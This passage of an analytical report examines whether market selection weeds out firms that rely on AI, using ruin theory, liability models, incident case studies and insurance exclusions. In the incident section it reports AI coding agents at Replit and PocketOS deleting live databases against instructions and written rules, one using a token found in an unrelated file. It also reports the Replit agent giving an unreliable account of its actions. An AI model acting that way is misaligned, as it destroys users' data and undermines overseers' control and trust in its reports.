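Consistent management also seems to help, at least in one industry. Rockart and Mitchell studied American women's general-interest magazines from 1991 to 2004 and measured how closely each publisher kept to simple decision rules over time. They were testing the sociologist Max Weber's view that following rules makes organizations faster and more reliable against Robert Merton's worry that it makes them unresponsive. Greater consistency was beneficial, as Weber's view predicts, but publishers found it hard to become more consistent. The study measured consistency in business decisions, not in the quality of the magazines.

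Tests of the wider theory are less favorable. Hannan and Freeman expected core changes to raise the risk of failure by disrupting reliable routines. Kelly and Amburgey found no such relationship among U.S. airlines between 1962 and 1985. In two earlier studies they review, two of four kinds of core change raised the risk of failure among voluntary organizations, and three of eight did among savings and loan associations. Change is only an indirect measure of unreliability, so these results mainly cast doubt on the idea that reorganizing is generally dangerous.

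Evidence from the age of organizations is also indirect. Singh and Lumsden report that in most studies older organizations were less likely to fail. Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts this if routines become more reliable with age, but the same pattern can appear when no organization improves. Suppose half of all new firms have a 20% chance of closing each year and the other half have a 5% chance. The overall closure rate falls from 12.5% in the first year to 7.6% in the tenth because most of the weaker firms have already closed. One study that allowed for such hidden differences between firms still found that failure rates fell with age, so these differences may not fully explain the pattern.

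None of these studies tested whether firms whose work varied more in quality were more likely to close. They make it plausible that selection works against visible instability but provide little direct evidence on firms that do good work nearly all the time.

### Which AI-performed work rewards low variance?

The models suggest sorting work by what the customer pays for and what a bad result costs.

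| Work | What earns money | Cost of a bad result | Effect of more variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll, bookkeeping, routine claims | Meeting a fixed standard | Repairs, penalties or a lost client | Harmful |
| Court filings | A sound argument with no false authorities | Sanctions, damage to the client's case | Mostly harmful |
| Advertising concepts, product ideas | The best idea | Little, if someone rejects it in time | Helpful |
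| Mathematical research with checked proofs | A solved problem | Computing time | Helpful |

In routine services such as payroll, a client gains nothing from work that is better than correct, but a mistake can be expensive. A firm should therefore prefer a slightly slower or less capable system for this work if it makes fewer serious mistakes. The same is largely true of court filings. In the LeTennier appeal, the accurate citations did not make up for 23 fake ones.

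A minimum standard protects reliable firms only if someone enforces it. In the consultant experiment, evaluators scored wrong recommendations written with AI higher than correct ones written without it. Clients who judge advice by how convincing it is may reward the less reliable firm, at least until they see the consequences.

High variance can be an advantage in research and design because one success may make up for many failures. If a firm asks for ten independent designs with a mean score of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best will score about 115 on average. With a standard deviation of 20, it will score about 131. AI makes such attempts cheap. In the test on open Erdős problems described earlier, Astra settled two of 68 on a budget of $300 per problem, or at most about $10,200 per problem settled. The 66 failures cost nothing beyond the computing because Lean checked every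 step.

This works only if the firm can recognize the best result and discard the others before they do harm. The variance must also come from occasional remarkable designs, which improve the firm's chance of winning a competition. A system that usually produces decent designs and occasionally deletes the project files doesn't improve that chance.

Many jobs combine both kinds of work. An architecture firm can ask AI for fifty unusual designs and develop the best one, since the other 49 cost little. The structural calculations for the chosen building must meet a minimum standard, and an unusually elegant calculation earns the firm nothing extra. The firm can therefore let AI experiment with the designs and use its most dependable method, human or AI, for the calculations.

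## How do firms with rare, very large errors fare under selection?

The threshold model assumed that results follow a bell curve, so results very far from the mean almost never occur. If a firm's worst error can cost more than all its other errors combined, its variance may not predict well whether it survives. Two firms can have the same average loss and the same variance, yet one can be thousands of times as likely to fail as the other.

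Ruin theory, which studies how insurers run out of money, explains how this happens. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced its basic model in 1903. Applying it to firms that rely on AI is only an analogy, and it assumes that losses from AI errors have a heavy tail, which the evidence on severity has not established.

### Capital, income and random losses

In the standard model, a firm starts with capital *u* and earns a steady income *c* per unit of time. Errors occur at random at an average rate *λ*, and each costs an independent random amount *X* with mean *μ*. At time *t* the firm has

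R(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t))

where *N*(*t*) is the number of errors so far. The firm fails if *R*(*t*) ever drops below zero, and *ψ*(*u*) is the chance that this ever happens. Income must exceed the average loss *λμ*, or the firm will eventually fail however much capital it has.

In the examples below, a firm makes one error per unit of time on average, the mean loss per error is 1, and income is 1.2 per unit of time, 20% more than expected losses. The firm has capital of 50, enough to pay for 50 average errors.

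If losses have a light enough tail, the chance of ruin has an exponential bound:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here *R* is the positive solution of *λ*(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = *cR*. Each extra unit of capital shrinks the bound by the same factor. For losses with an exponential distribution, *R* is 1/6 in the example. The formula in Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, then gives

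ψ(50) = (1/1.2) × e^(−50/6) ≈ 0.02%

Doubling the capital to 100 cuts the chance to about one in 21 million.

Heavy-tailed losses have no such bound, because E[e^(RX)] is infinite for every positive *R*. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, credit the standard result for this case to Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*. For a broad class of heavy tails and a large *u*,

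ψ(u) ≈ [λ / (c − λμ)] × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > x) dx

Suppose the chance of a loss above *x* is (1 + *x*/2)^(−3). This Pareto-type distribution has a mean of 1 and a tail exponent of 3, so doubling the size of a very large loss makes it about eight times rarer. With capital of 50, the integral from 50 upward is 1/26², and the formula gives a risk of 5/676, or about 0.7%. With capital of 100, the risk is about 0.2%, so doubling the capital cuts the risk by a factor of only about four.

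The formula is accurate only for very large capital, and 50 is not large enough. *Efficient simulation of ruin probabilities when claims are mixtures of heavy and light tails* (Albrecher, Bladt and Vatamidou, 2020) gives an exact series for the same model. Evaluating the series numerically gives a ruin probability of about 2.5% for capital of 50 and 0.36% for capital of 100.

The Pareto-type losses have a variance of 3, compared with 1 for the exponential losses, so variance could explain part of the difference. The table therefore includes a light-tailed case with the same mean and variance as the Pareto-type losses, in which half the errors cause no loss and the other half cause exponentially distributed losses with a mean of 2.

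| Capital | Exponential losses, variance 1 | Light-tailed losses, variance 3 | Pareto-type losses, variance 3 | Pareto-type losses, approximate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 in 21 million | 0.02% | 0.36% | 0.2% |
| 200 | under 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 21 million | 0.06% | 0.05% |

With capital of 50, the two cases with a variance of 3 differ by a factor of about two, so variance is a tolerable guide. With capital of 200, they differ by a factor of about 13,000, so variance is most misleading for firms whose capital makes them look well protected.

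A firm may also underestimate the variance itself. A loss above 50 occurs on average once in 17,576 errors, so a firm that has recorded 1,000 errors has a 94% chance of having seen none. Such losses make up about 0.4% of the average loss per error but 11% of the average squared loss, which determines the variance.

The tail exponent doesn't determine the risk by itself either. Konstantinidis (1999), in *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, tested the approximate formula on Pareto losses with an exponent of 3.01 and a mean of 1. For capital of 50 and a 20% margin, the true chance of ruin was between 0.034% and 0.072%, far below the 2.5% in the table. No loss in that distribution is smaller than two-thirds of the mean, which leaves less of the total for extreme losses and makes a loss above 50 about 25 times rarer.

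In the same test, the formula gave a 0.57% chance of ruin at a 1% margin, but the true chance was between 26% and 61%. A firm that keeps only a thin margin because it passes nearly all its savings from AI on to customers could therefore be in much more danger than the formula suggests.

Heavy-tailed costs can matter even when only a few errors have them. Albrecher and colleagues studied mixtures in which most losses are light-tailed and a few are heavy-tailed. If nine errors in ten have exponential costs and the tenth has the Pareto-type cost, the formula gives a ruin chance of about 0.02% with capital of 100, roughly 4,000 times the chance with exponential costs alone.

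### How one loss causes ruin

Suppose two errors together cost more than 50. If their costs are exponential, the chance that either one alone cost more than 50 is only 4%, because many combinations, such as 20 and 30 or 25 and 25, are about equally likely. If the costs follow the Pareto-type distribution, the chance is about 94%, because one enormous loss is much more likely than two very large ones. The mathematician Zwart calls this the principle of a single big jump and credits the theorem behind it to A. Nagaev in 1969.

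How a firm fails depends on whether its losses are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Goldie and Klüppelberg explain that ruin from light-tailed losses usually follows a long run of unusually bad results, as if the firm's average loss had risen. With heavy-tailed losses, the firm typically has ordinary results until one loss exceeds everything it has. Lenders and managers who watch for a gradual decline would have a good chance of seeing the first kind of failure coming, but little chance of seeing the second.

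This also explains the approximate formula. In the example, the firm adds about 0.2 to its capital per unit of time, so after time *t* it has about 50 + 0.2*t*. It fails if an error at that time costs more than that amount. Adding up the chances over all future times gives 5/676, as before. The true chance is higher because the calculation leaves out cases in which ordinary losses drain some of the capital before a large loss arrives.

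A firm that keeps its profits becomes safer over time. In the approximation, half the total risk comes in roughly the first 100 errors, by which time the firm has usually built its capital up to about 70. But if the owners take out all the profits and keep capital at 50, the risk per error stays the same. Each error has a one in 17,576 chance of costing more than 50, which adds up to about 5.5% for every 1,000 errors, and the firm will fail if it continues long enough.

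### Years of good results before a collapse

Consider a firm that does 1,000 tasks a year with AI and makes a fatal error, one large enough to ruin it, once in 10,000 tasks on average. The chance of five years without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

During those years the firm has lower costs than rivals that check everything, and it can use the savings to cut prices or expand. An insurer that left earthquakes out of its premiums would have the same advantage until the next earthquake. If the fatal error does $20 million of damage, it adds an average of $2,000 to the true cost of each task, but none of this appears in the firm's accounts until the error happens.

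As a firm grows, it does more tasks, so a fatal error tends to come sooner. The next table compares many firms that rely on AI and grow by 25% a year until they fail with an equal number of careful firms that grow by 10% a year and never make a fatal error. Both growth rates are assumptions. Every firm starts at size 1 with 1,000 tasks in the first year, and its number of tasks grows with its size. Each group's total size is divided by its original number of firms, with failed firms counted as zero.

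| After | AI-reliant firms still open | Size of each survivor | Total for AI-reliant group | Total for careful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 3 years | 68% | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 years | 44% | 3.05 | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| 10 years | 4% | 9.31 | 0.33 | 2.59 |

For three years, the AI-reliant group does at least as well as the careful group, even though a third of its firms have failed by then. Selection then strongly favors the careful group. The surviving AI-reliant firms still look better every year, and after ten years each is 3.6 times as large as a careful firm. Anyone who looked only at the leading firms would draw the wrong conclusion throughout the decade.

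An industry can discover the danger of rare, very large errors sooner than a single firm can. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that ruins the firm, and ten firms each do 1,000 tasks a year with independent errors, there is a 63% chance that at least one firm will fail in the first year. Rivals can learn from the failure if they find out what caused it and believe that it could happen to them. They may instead blame the failed firm's staff or its choice of model.

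Rapid changes in AI make a clean record even harder to interpret. At 1,000 tasks a year, a firm would need 30 years to complete the 30,000 tasks without a severe error that show a rate below one in 10,000. It will probably replace its model many times before then, and each new model may have different weak spots. Customers, like the users in Gans's model, cannot see a system's weak spots, so they cannot reward the firms that avoid them. Gans also points out that fear of rare catastrophes can lead people to reject a useful tool, so not knowing how likely such errors are can make people too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

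### Losses larger than the firm

People and firms cannot lose more than they have. A person with assets of $30,000, for example, would lose the same amount from a court judgment of $100,000 as from one of $30,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that people and firms who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause will therefore tend to take too many risks and too little care to prevent accidents.

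In Shavell's model, someone chooses a level of care *x*, measured by its cost, and *p*(*x*) is the resulting chance of an accident that does harm *H*. The best choice for society minimizes

x + p(x)H

If a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average gains and losses, has assets *y* smaller than the harm *H* they might cause, they act roughly as if the harm were only *y*. Under strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, someone with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

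A firm that uses AI could face the same choice. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of making an error that does $20 million of harm. Checking would cost $500,000 a year and cut the chance to 5%. This would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, twice what it costs. But a firm with only $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so checking reduces its own expected loss by $50,000 a year, and a manager who considers only the firm's money will not pay for it.

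The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, the firm in this example gains from checking only if it has more than about $10 million in assets. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so checking removes the whole 10% chance of having to pay and is worthwhile with assets of more than about $5 million. Shavell found the same advantage of negligence in general, although firms with very few assets still take too little care under either rule.

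Limited liability can make a strategy profitable for the owners even if it eventually destroys the firm. If they invest $1 million in the firm and take out an extra $300,000 a year by skipping the checks, they will receive about $3 million on average before the fatal error. They then lose their $1 million, and clients bear the other $19 million of the harm. The owners may also be able to start a new firm and do the same, so the practice can continue after selection removes the first firm.

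Liability insurance could make the firm pay for more of the risk, but a firm that can lose no more than its assets has less reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium covers harm that would otherwise fall on victims. In the model, a risk-neutral buyer never chooses such coverage, and a risk-averse one buys it only with enough assets. Insurance can also reduce care if the insurer cannot observe the buyer's precautions. Shavell (2005) considered requiring people to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance before engaging in a risky activity.

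### How much protection does size give?

A larger firm averages its losses over more tasks, but this works more slowly when losses have a heavy tail. Take the chance that the average loss over *n* errors is more than twice its expected value. For exponential losses with *n* = 100, it is less than one in 20 trillion. For heavy-tailed losses, a result in Goldie and Klüppelberg says that a large excess over the expected total usually comes from one loss, so the chance of an excess above *nμ* is roughly

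n × P(X > nμ)

With the Pareto-type losses, this probability is about one in 1,300 for 100 errors and one in 126,000 for 1,000 errors. Larger firms are still much steadier, but far less so than the bell curve implies.

Some heavy tails further reduce the benefit of averaging losses over more tasks. When the tail exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite. Nair, Wierman and Zwart explain in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that sums of such losses don't converge to a bell curve and can be heavy-tailed themselves. A firm usually needs four times as many tasks to halve the typical spread of its average loss, but with a tail exponent of 1.5 it needs eight times as many.

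Size also protects a firm only if its capital grows faster than its individual losses. Suppose the firm with Pareto-type losses becomes ten times as large, with ten times the capital and errors of the same size. Its capital rises from 50 to 500 times the mean loss, and by the approximate formula, its chance of ruin falls from 2.5% to about 0.008%. If it instead grows by taking contracts ten times as large, each error costs ten times as much, so its capital remains 50 times the mean loss and its chance of ruin remains 2.5%.

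Averaging also fails when one mistake affects many clients. Klinge and Schmeck studied insurers whose claims arrive in clusters, as when a hailstorm damages thousands of cars at once. They kept the expected total loss the same and changed only the timing. Clustering made ruin more likely in every light-tailed case they analyzed, and could turn light-tailed losses into heavy-tailed ones.

Errors that affect many clients at once can greatly increase a firm's chance of ruin. In the exponential example, a firm with capital of 50 had a 0.02% chance of ruin. If the same faulty AI advice instead reaches ten clients at a time and costs each of them the same random amount, each event costs ten times as much. With such events one-tenth as frequent, the expected total loss doesn't change, but the chance of ruin rises to 36%.

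Even a small share of clustered losses can make ruin much more likely when some clusters are very large. In one of Klinge and Schmeck's examples, a tenth of losses arrive in clusters and the rest arrive separately. If the tail exponent of the cluster sizes is 2, their formula gives a ruin chance of about one in 8,000 for capital of 100 and a 20% margin, compared with one in 21 million without clusters.

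A large firm that uses one model for everything may therefore have less protection than its number of tasks suggests. It could divide clients among different systems, which would help only if the systems make different mistakes. It could also introduce changes to a few clients at a time, which would help only if someone notices a problem before the change reaches everyone.

### When rivals use the same model

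Errors that hit several firms at once also change how selection works. Suppose five rivals each have a 10% chance of a fatal error in a year. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one firm will fail, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five will. If the firms all use the same model and a flaw in it is the only cause of fatal errors, there is a 10% chance that all five fail and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is 0.5 per year in both cases.

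When firms' errors are independent, customers can move from the failed firm to its rivals. But an error shared by all five firms harms them at the same time, so none falls behind the others. If the error is costly but every firm survives it, their ranking may not change. A manager who worries mainly about falling behind rivals therefore has less reason to avoid a risk that everyone shares.

A shared error can still favor firms with more capital. If it costs each firm 30, firms with capital of 50 survive and those with 20 fail. This selects for financial reserves, but the survivors may be no more careful with AI than the firms that failed.

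A careful sixth firm that does not use the model could gain the whole market when the others fail, but it has to stay in business until then while cheaper rivals take its customers. If the shared error has a 10% chance of occurring each year, the firm has a 35% chance of waiting more than ten years. Careful firms may therefore go out of business before the error occurs.

Tests have found that models often make the same mistakes. Because firms differ in their clients, checks and exposures, a shared weakness may still cause large losses at one firm years before it does at another. Simultaneous losses are more likely when something triggers the weakness everywhere at once, such as a faulty model update or a new law that the model misreads.

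### What decides the outcome

The spread of a practice depends on whether its faster growth makes up for the firms it destroys. If AI-reliant firms face the same annual chance of ruin *h* at any size, and they grow at a rate *a* while careful firms grow at a rate *b*, the AI-reliant group gains ground on average when

(1 + a)(1 − h) > 1 + b

If one task in 10,000 causes a fatal error and a firm does 1,000 tasks a year, its annual risk of a fatal error, *h*, is about 9.5%. If careful firms grow by 10% a year, firms using the risky practice need to grow by more than about 21.6% for the practice to spread. In the table they grew by 25% and still lost, because their annual risk rose with their size. If they could expand without raising that risk, the practice would spread even though 39% of the firms using it would fail within five years.

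Selection is most likely to remove firms with rare, very large errors when fatal errors are frequent enough to outweigh these firms' growth advantage and hit rivals at different times. Careful firms must also survive long enough to take over the failed firms' customers. Owners with a lot of their own money at risk may drop the error-prone practice before it ruins them.

Work practices that risk rare, very large errors may persist under selection when all the main rivals share the risk, or when new firms using the same methods replace those that fail. Selection also has little effect when the errors are very rare. If an error that would destroy the firm occurs once in a million tasks, a firm doing 1,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% annual chance of making it. An extra 0.11 percentage points of annual growth is enough to offset that risk, even if each error does enormous harm to clients.

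Rapid improvement in AI could make the early risk worth taking. If the rate of fatal errors started at one in 10,000 tasks and halved every year, a firm doing 1,000 tasks a year would have about an 82% chance of never making one. If its tasks grew by 25% a year, the chance would still be about 77%, and after five years the AI-reliant group would be about one and a half times as large as the careful group. This assumes that firms don't respond to better models by giving them work in which an error can do more damage.

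## How have customers, investors and insurers responded to severe automated errors?

In the best-known cases of AI agents deleting a company's data, both the company that lost the data and the maker of the tool stayed in business. Older automation failures had harsher outcomes. The outcome depended largely on whether anyone could undo the damage, how much capital the firm had, and whether a regulator could stop it from operating.

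### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to act without approval.

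Asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions without a reliable record of why it took them. The agent also told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function would not work in this case, but he recovered the data.

The damage was possible because the agent could change the live database while it was still developing the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development from the live database, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin told Fortune that these were important steps but that such tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses. Investors still backed Replit, which announced two months later that it had raised $250 million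 at a valuation of $3 billion, more than twice its 2023 valuation.

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, suffered a more disruptive loss on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. The founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post that the hosting company ETC Maryland (2026) republished. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. When a login credential didn't match, Cursor tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

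To delete the volume, the agent used an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it. A single command deleted both in nine seconds, although the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

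The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database but were still being billed.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes this period as downtime, but according to Crane's post, it was the time spent waiting for an answer. By then, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its data.

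Railway recovered PocketOS's data within about three days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also changed its system so that deletions by programs can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that PocketOS then returned to normal. The published accounts don't show whether PocketOS lost customers.

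Railway kept selling to people who use agents after being publicly blamed for its design. In September, its *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced isolated computers for coding agents. The company was still operating in November, when *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) described a separate attack in which an intruder obtained secret settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Those figures imply more than five million workspaces in total, although many may be inactive and the total doesn't show whether customers left after April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion.

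Other Railway customers could not count on the same help. In the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. The reply was that PocketOS's case was different because its agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own system. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked about another deleted database, and Railway's support bot answered that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. It is unclear whether AI was involved in either case, but they suggest that PocketOS might not have recovered its data if its agent had erased it with a database command instead of deleting the volume.

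Chandler describes a similar incident from March 2026. A Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data from a backup within 24 hours. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, responded by adding more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, none of which involved the agent itself.

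### Deloitte's refund

An error in a written report is usually easier to correct. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited nonexistent academic work and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected report, which disclosed the use of a version of GPT-4o, and refunded the last installment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

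The refund was tiny relative to the Deloitte network's worldwide revenue of about $70 billion a year. In the week the refund became public, Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A month later, The Independent, a Canadian news site, found citations of nonexistent research in a health staffing report for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million.

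The refund alone was probably not enough to make Deloitte check its work more carefully. Deloitte's reputation is worth far more than the refund, but one weak report does it little harm when the firm produces thousands. A small consultancy that depended on a few government contracts might not have recovered from such a report. In the same way, a court's suspension can harm a lawyer working alone more than a large firm.

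### Knight Capital

The case of Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, shows how quickly an automated error can exhaust a firm's capital, though the error was in ordinary software, not AI. According to a 2013 order by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers before trading on August 1, 2012. A setting in the new code activated an obsolete function on the eighth server, which sent out orders without tracking whether customers' requests had already been filled.

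Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

The stock exchange canceled the trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight could not undo most of its losses. Its shares fell about 75% in two days, and several large brokers temporarily sent their orders elsewhere. Within a week, investors put in $400 million for securities they could convert into roughly 70% of the company. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013.

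Knight survived as a business, but its original shareholders lost most of their investment. This is close to the pattern ruin theory predicts for heavy-tailed losses, in which a single loss overwhelms a firm that had looked healthy. The trading loss hurt Knight far more than the SEC's $12 million fine, which was under 3% of that loss.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), lost its business for different reasons. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. The software carried out this maneuver, which would have been safe after a minor collision, because it had misjudged the type of collision.

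California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had failed to tell it about the dragging. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing the dragging and nobody mentioned it. After the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

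GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was not the only cause. But the suspension had kept Cruise from earning revenue or gaining experience while its main rival grew.

That rival, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed through Phoenix, and Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault. It kept its permits and by April 2025 was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

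The comparison between Cruise and Waymo fits the idea that selection favors the more dependable firm, but it can't separate the effects of dependability from those of disclosure and funding. Cruise might have kept its permits if its staff had described the dragging clearly, and Waymo might have struggled if Alphabet had been less willing to pay for years of losses. The incidents also differed in severity, since Waymo's towing collisions injured nobody.

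### Why some firms closed and others did not

| Case | Could the damage be undone? | What happened to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Yes | Raised $250 million two months later |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes, after about three days | Returned to normal |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Mostly, with a corrected report | Partial refund, continued to expand its use of AI |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Only a small part | Rescued, then merged |
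| Cruise, 2023 | No | Lost its permits, later closed its taxi service |

Whether the damage could be reversed explains more about the responses than any other factor. PocketOS and Knight both made an enormous error in a very short time, but PocketOS could get its database back and Knight could not get its money back. PocketOS's recovery depended on another firm, Railway, having decided to keep disaster backups. Without them, the same nine-second command would have permanently erased three months of records.

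When nobody can undo the damage from an error, a firm's survival can depend on capital. Knight had assets and a business that investors considered worth saving. A firm that made the same error but had nothing to offer a rescuer would have closed. GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year and could have afforded to continue, but it chose to stop.

Regulators have the most influence where a firm needs permission to operate. Cruise had to stop operating even though the direct cost of the accident was small compared with what GM had already spent. No agency licenses database software or consulting reports in the same way, so customers provide most of the response to errors in these fields.

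The tools' makers were also well protected by their contracts. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other leading developers have similar terms. Under such a contract, a firm that pays $30,000 a year for a model and loses $3 million because of an error could recover at most 1% of its loss. The developers cover some copyright claims in full. For most other errors, market pressure falls first on the firm that uses the model, even though that firm may have had little to do with the fault.

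These cases are a poor sample for judging how often firms survive. They became famous because the damage was dramatic or the firm was well known. A small business that lost its data and closed might never have published an account.

### What share prices show

An event study measures investors' reaction to many similar events instead of a few famous ones. It starts by estimating how much a company's shares would normally move with the market, then subtracts that from the actual change:

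abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *α* and *β* come from the company's past returns. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2, so the share usually moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. If the share falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the abnormal return is −3% + 1.2% = −1.8%.

Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman applied this method to American airlines in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). They studied serious accidents from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and found that the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, a loss far smaller than the total harm an accident did. They found little sign that accidents drove passengers away from an airline before the industry was deregulated in 1978, and only weak evidence that accidents modestly reduced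 demand after deregulation.

A loss of 1% is not enough to close an airline. Insurance paid for much of the direct damage, so shareholders did not bear the full cost. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) that share prices fell significantly when the airline was at fault but not when it was blameless. Higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the loss, so a careless airline can lose money even if passengers don't react.

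The airline results may not carry over to AI. A crash is public, and investigators publish its cause, whereas a client may never learn that a bad recommendation came from a model. Safety rules had also already removed the most dangerous airlines from the market.

There is much less evidence on how AI incidents affect share prices. In February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, losing about $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false claim about a space telescope. The error cost almost nothing to fix, and investors were also comparing Google with Microsoft, which had just presented a rival AI search product. Most of the fall therefore probably reflected doubts about Google's competitive position.

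Share prices are also a poor measure of how investors responded in most of the cases above. PocketOS and Replit are private, Deloitte is a network of partnerships, and Cruise was part of a much larger company. Of the five, only Knight had shares whose price mainly reflected the business that made the error.

### The insurance exclusions

Insurers have more reason than most investors to study rare losses, because they pay for them. Many US insurers are preparing to stop covering losses from generative AI.

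The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers can adopt. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* says that its forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure people or damage property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

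| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions broad. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

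Insurers have filed these exclusions widely, but nobody knows how many policies contain them. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records are filings with state regulators, not policies as the title suggests. An insurer that files one form in 49 states creates 49 records, so fewer than 50 insurers could account for all 2,369.

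An insurer that files for an exclusion can use it but does not have to. According to CSIS, AIG has filed for one but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may also discourage insurers from using them, because businesses that rely on AI could move to an insurer that still covers it.

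By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from coverage, according to a report in the technology news site The Information that CSIS cites.

The standard exclusions would not affect most of the errors described earlier. An invented citation, a bad recommendation or a misread share price usually causes a financial loss without injury or damage to physical property. Businesses normally insure such losses under professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions policies, or under technology and cyber policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out that traditional insurance still covers many AI-related losses.

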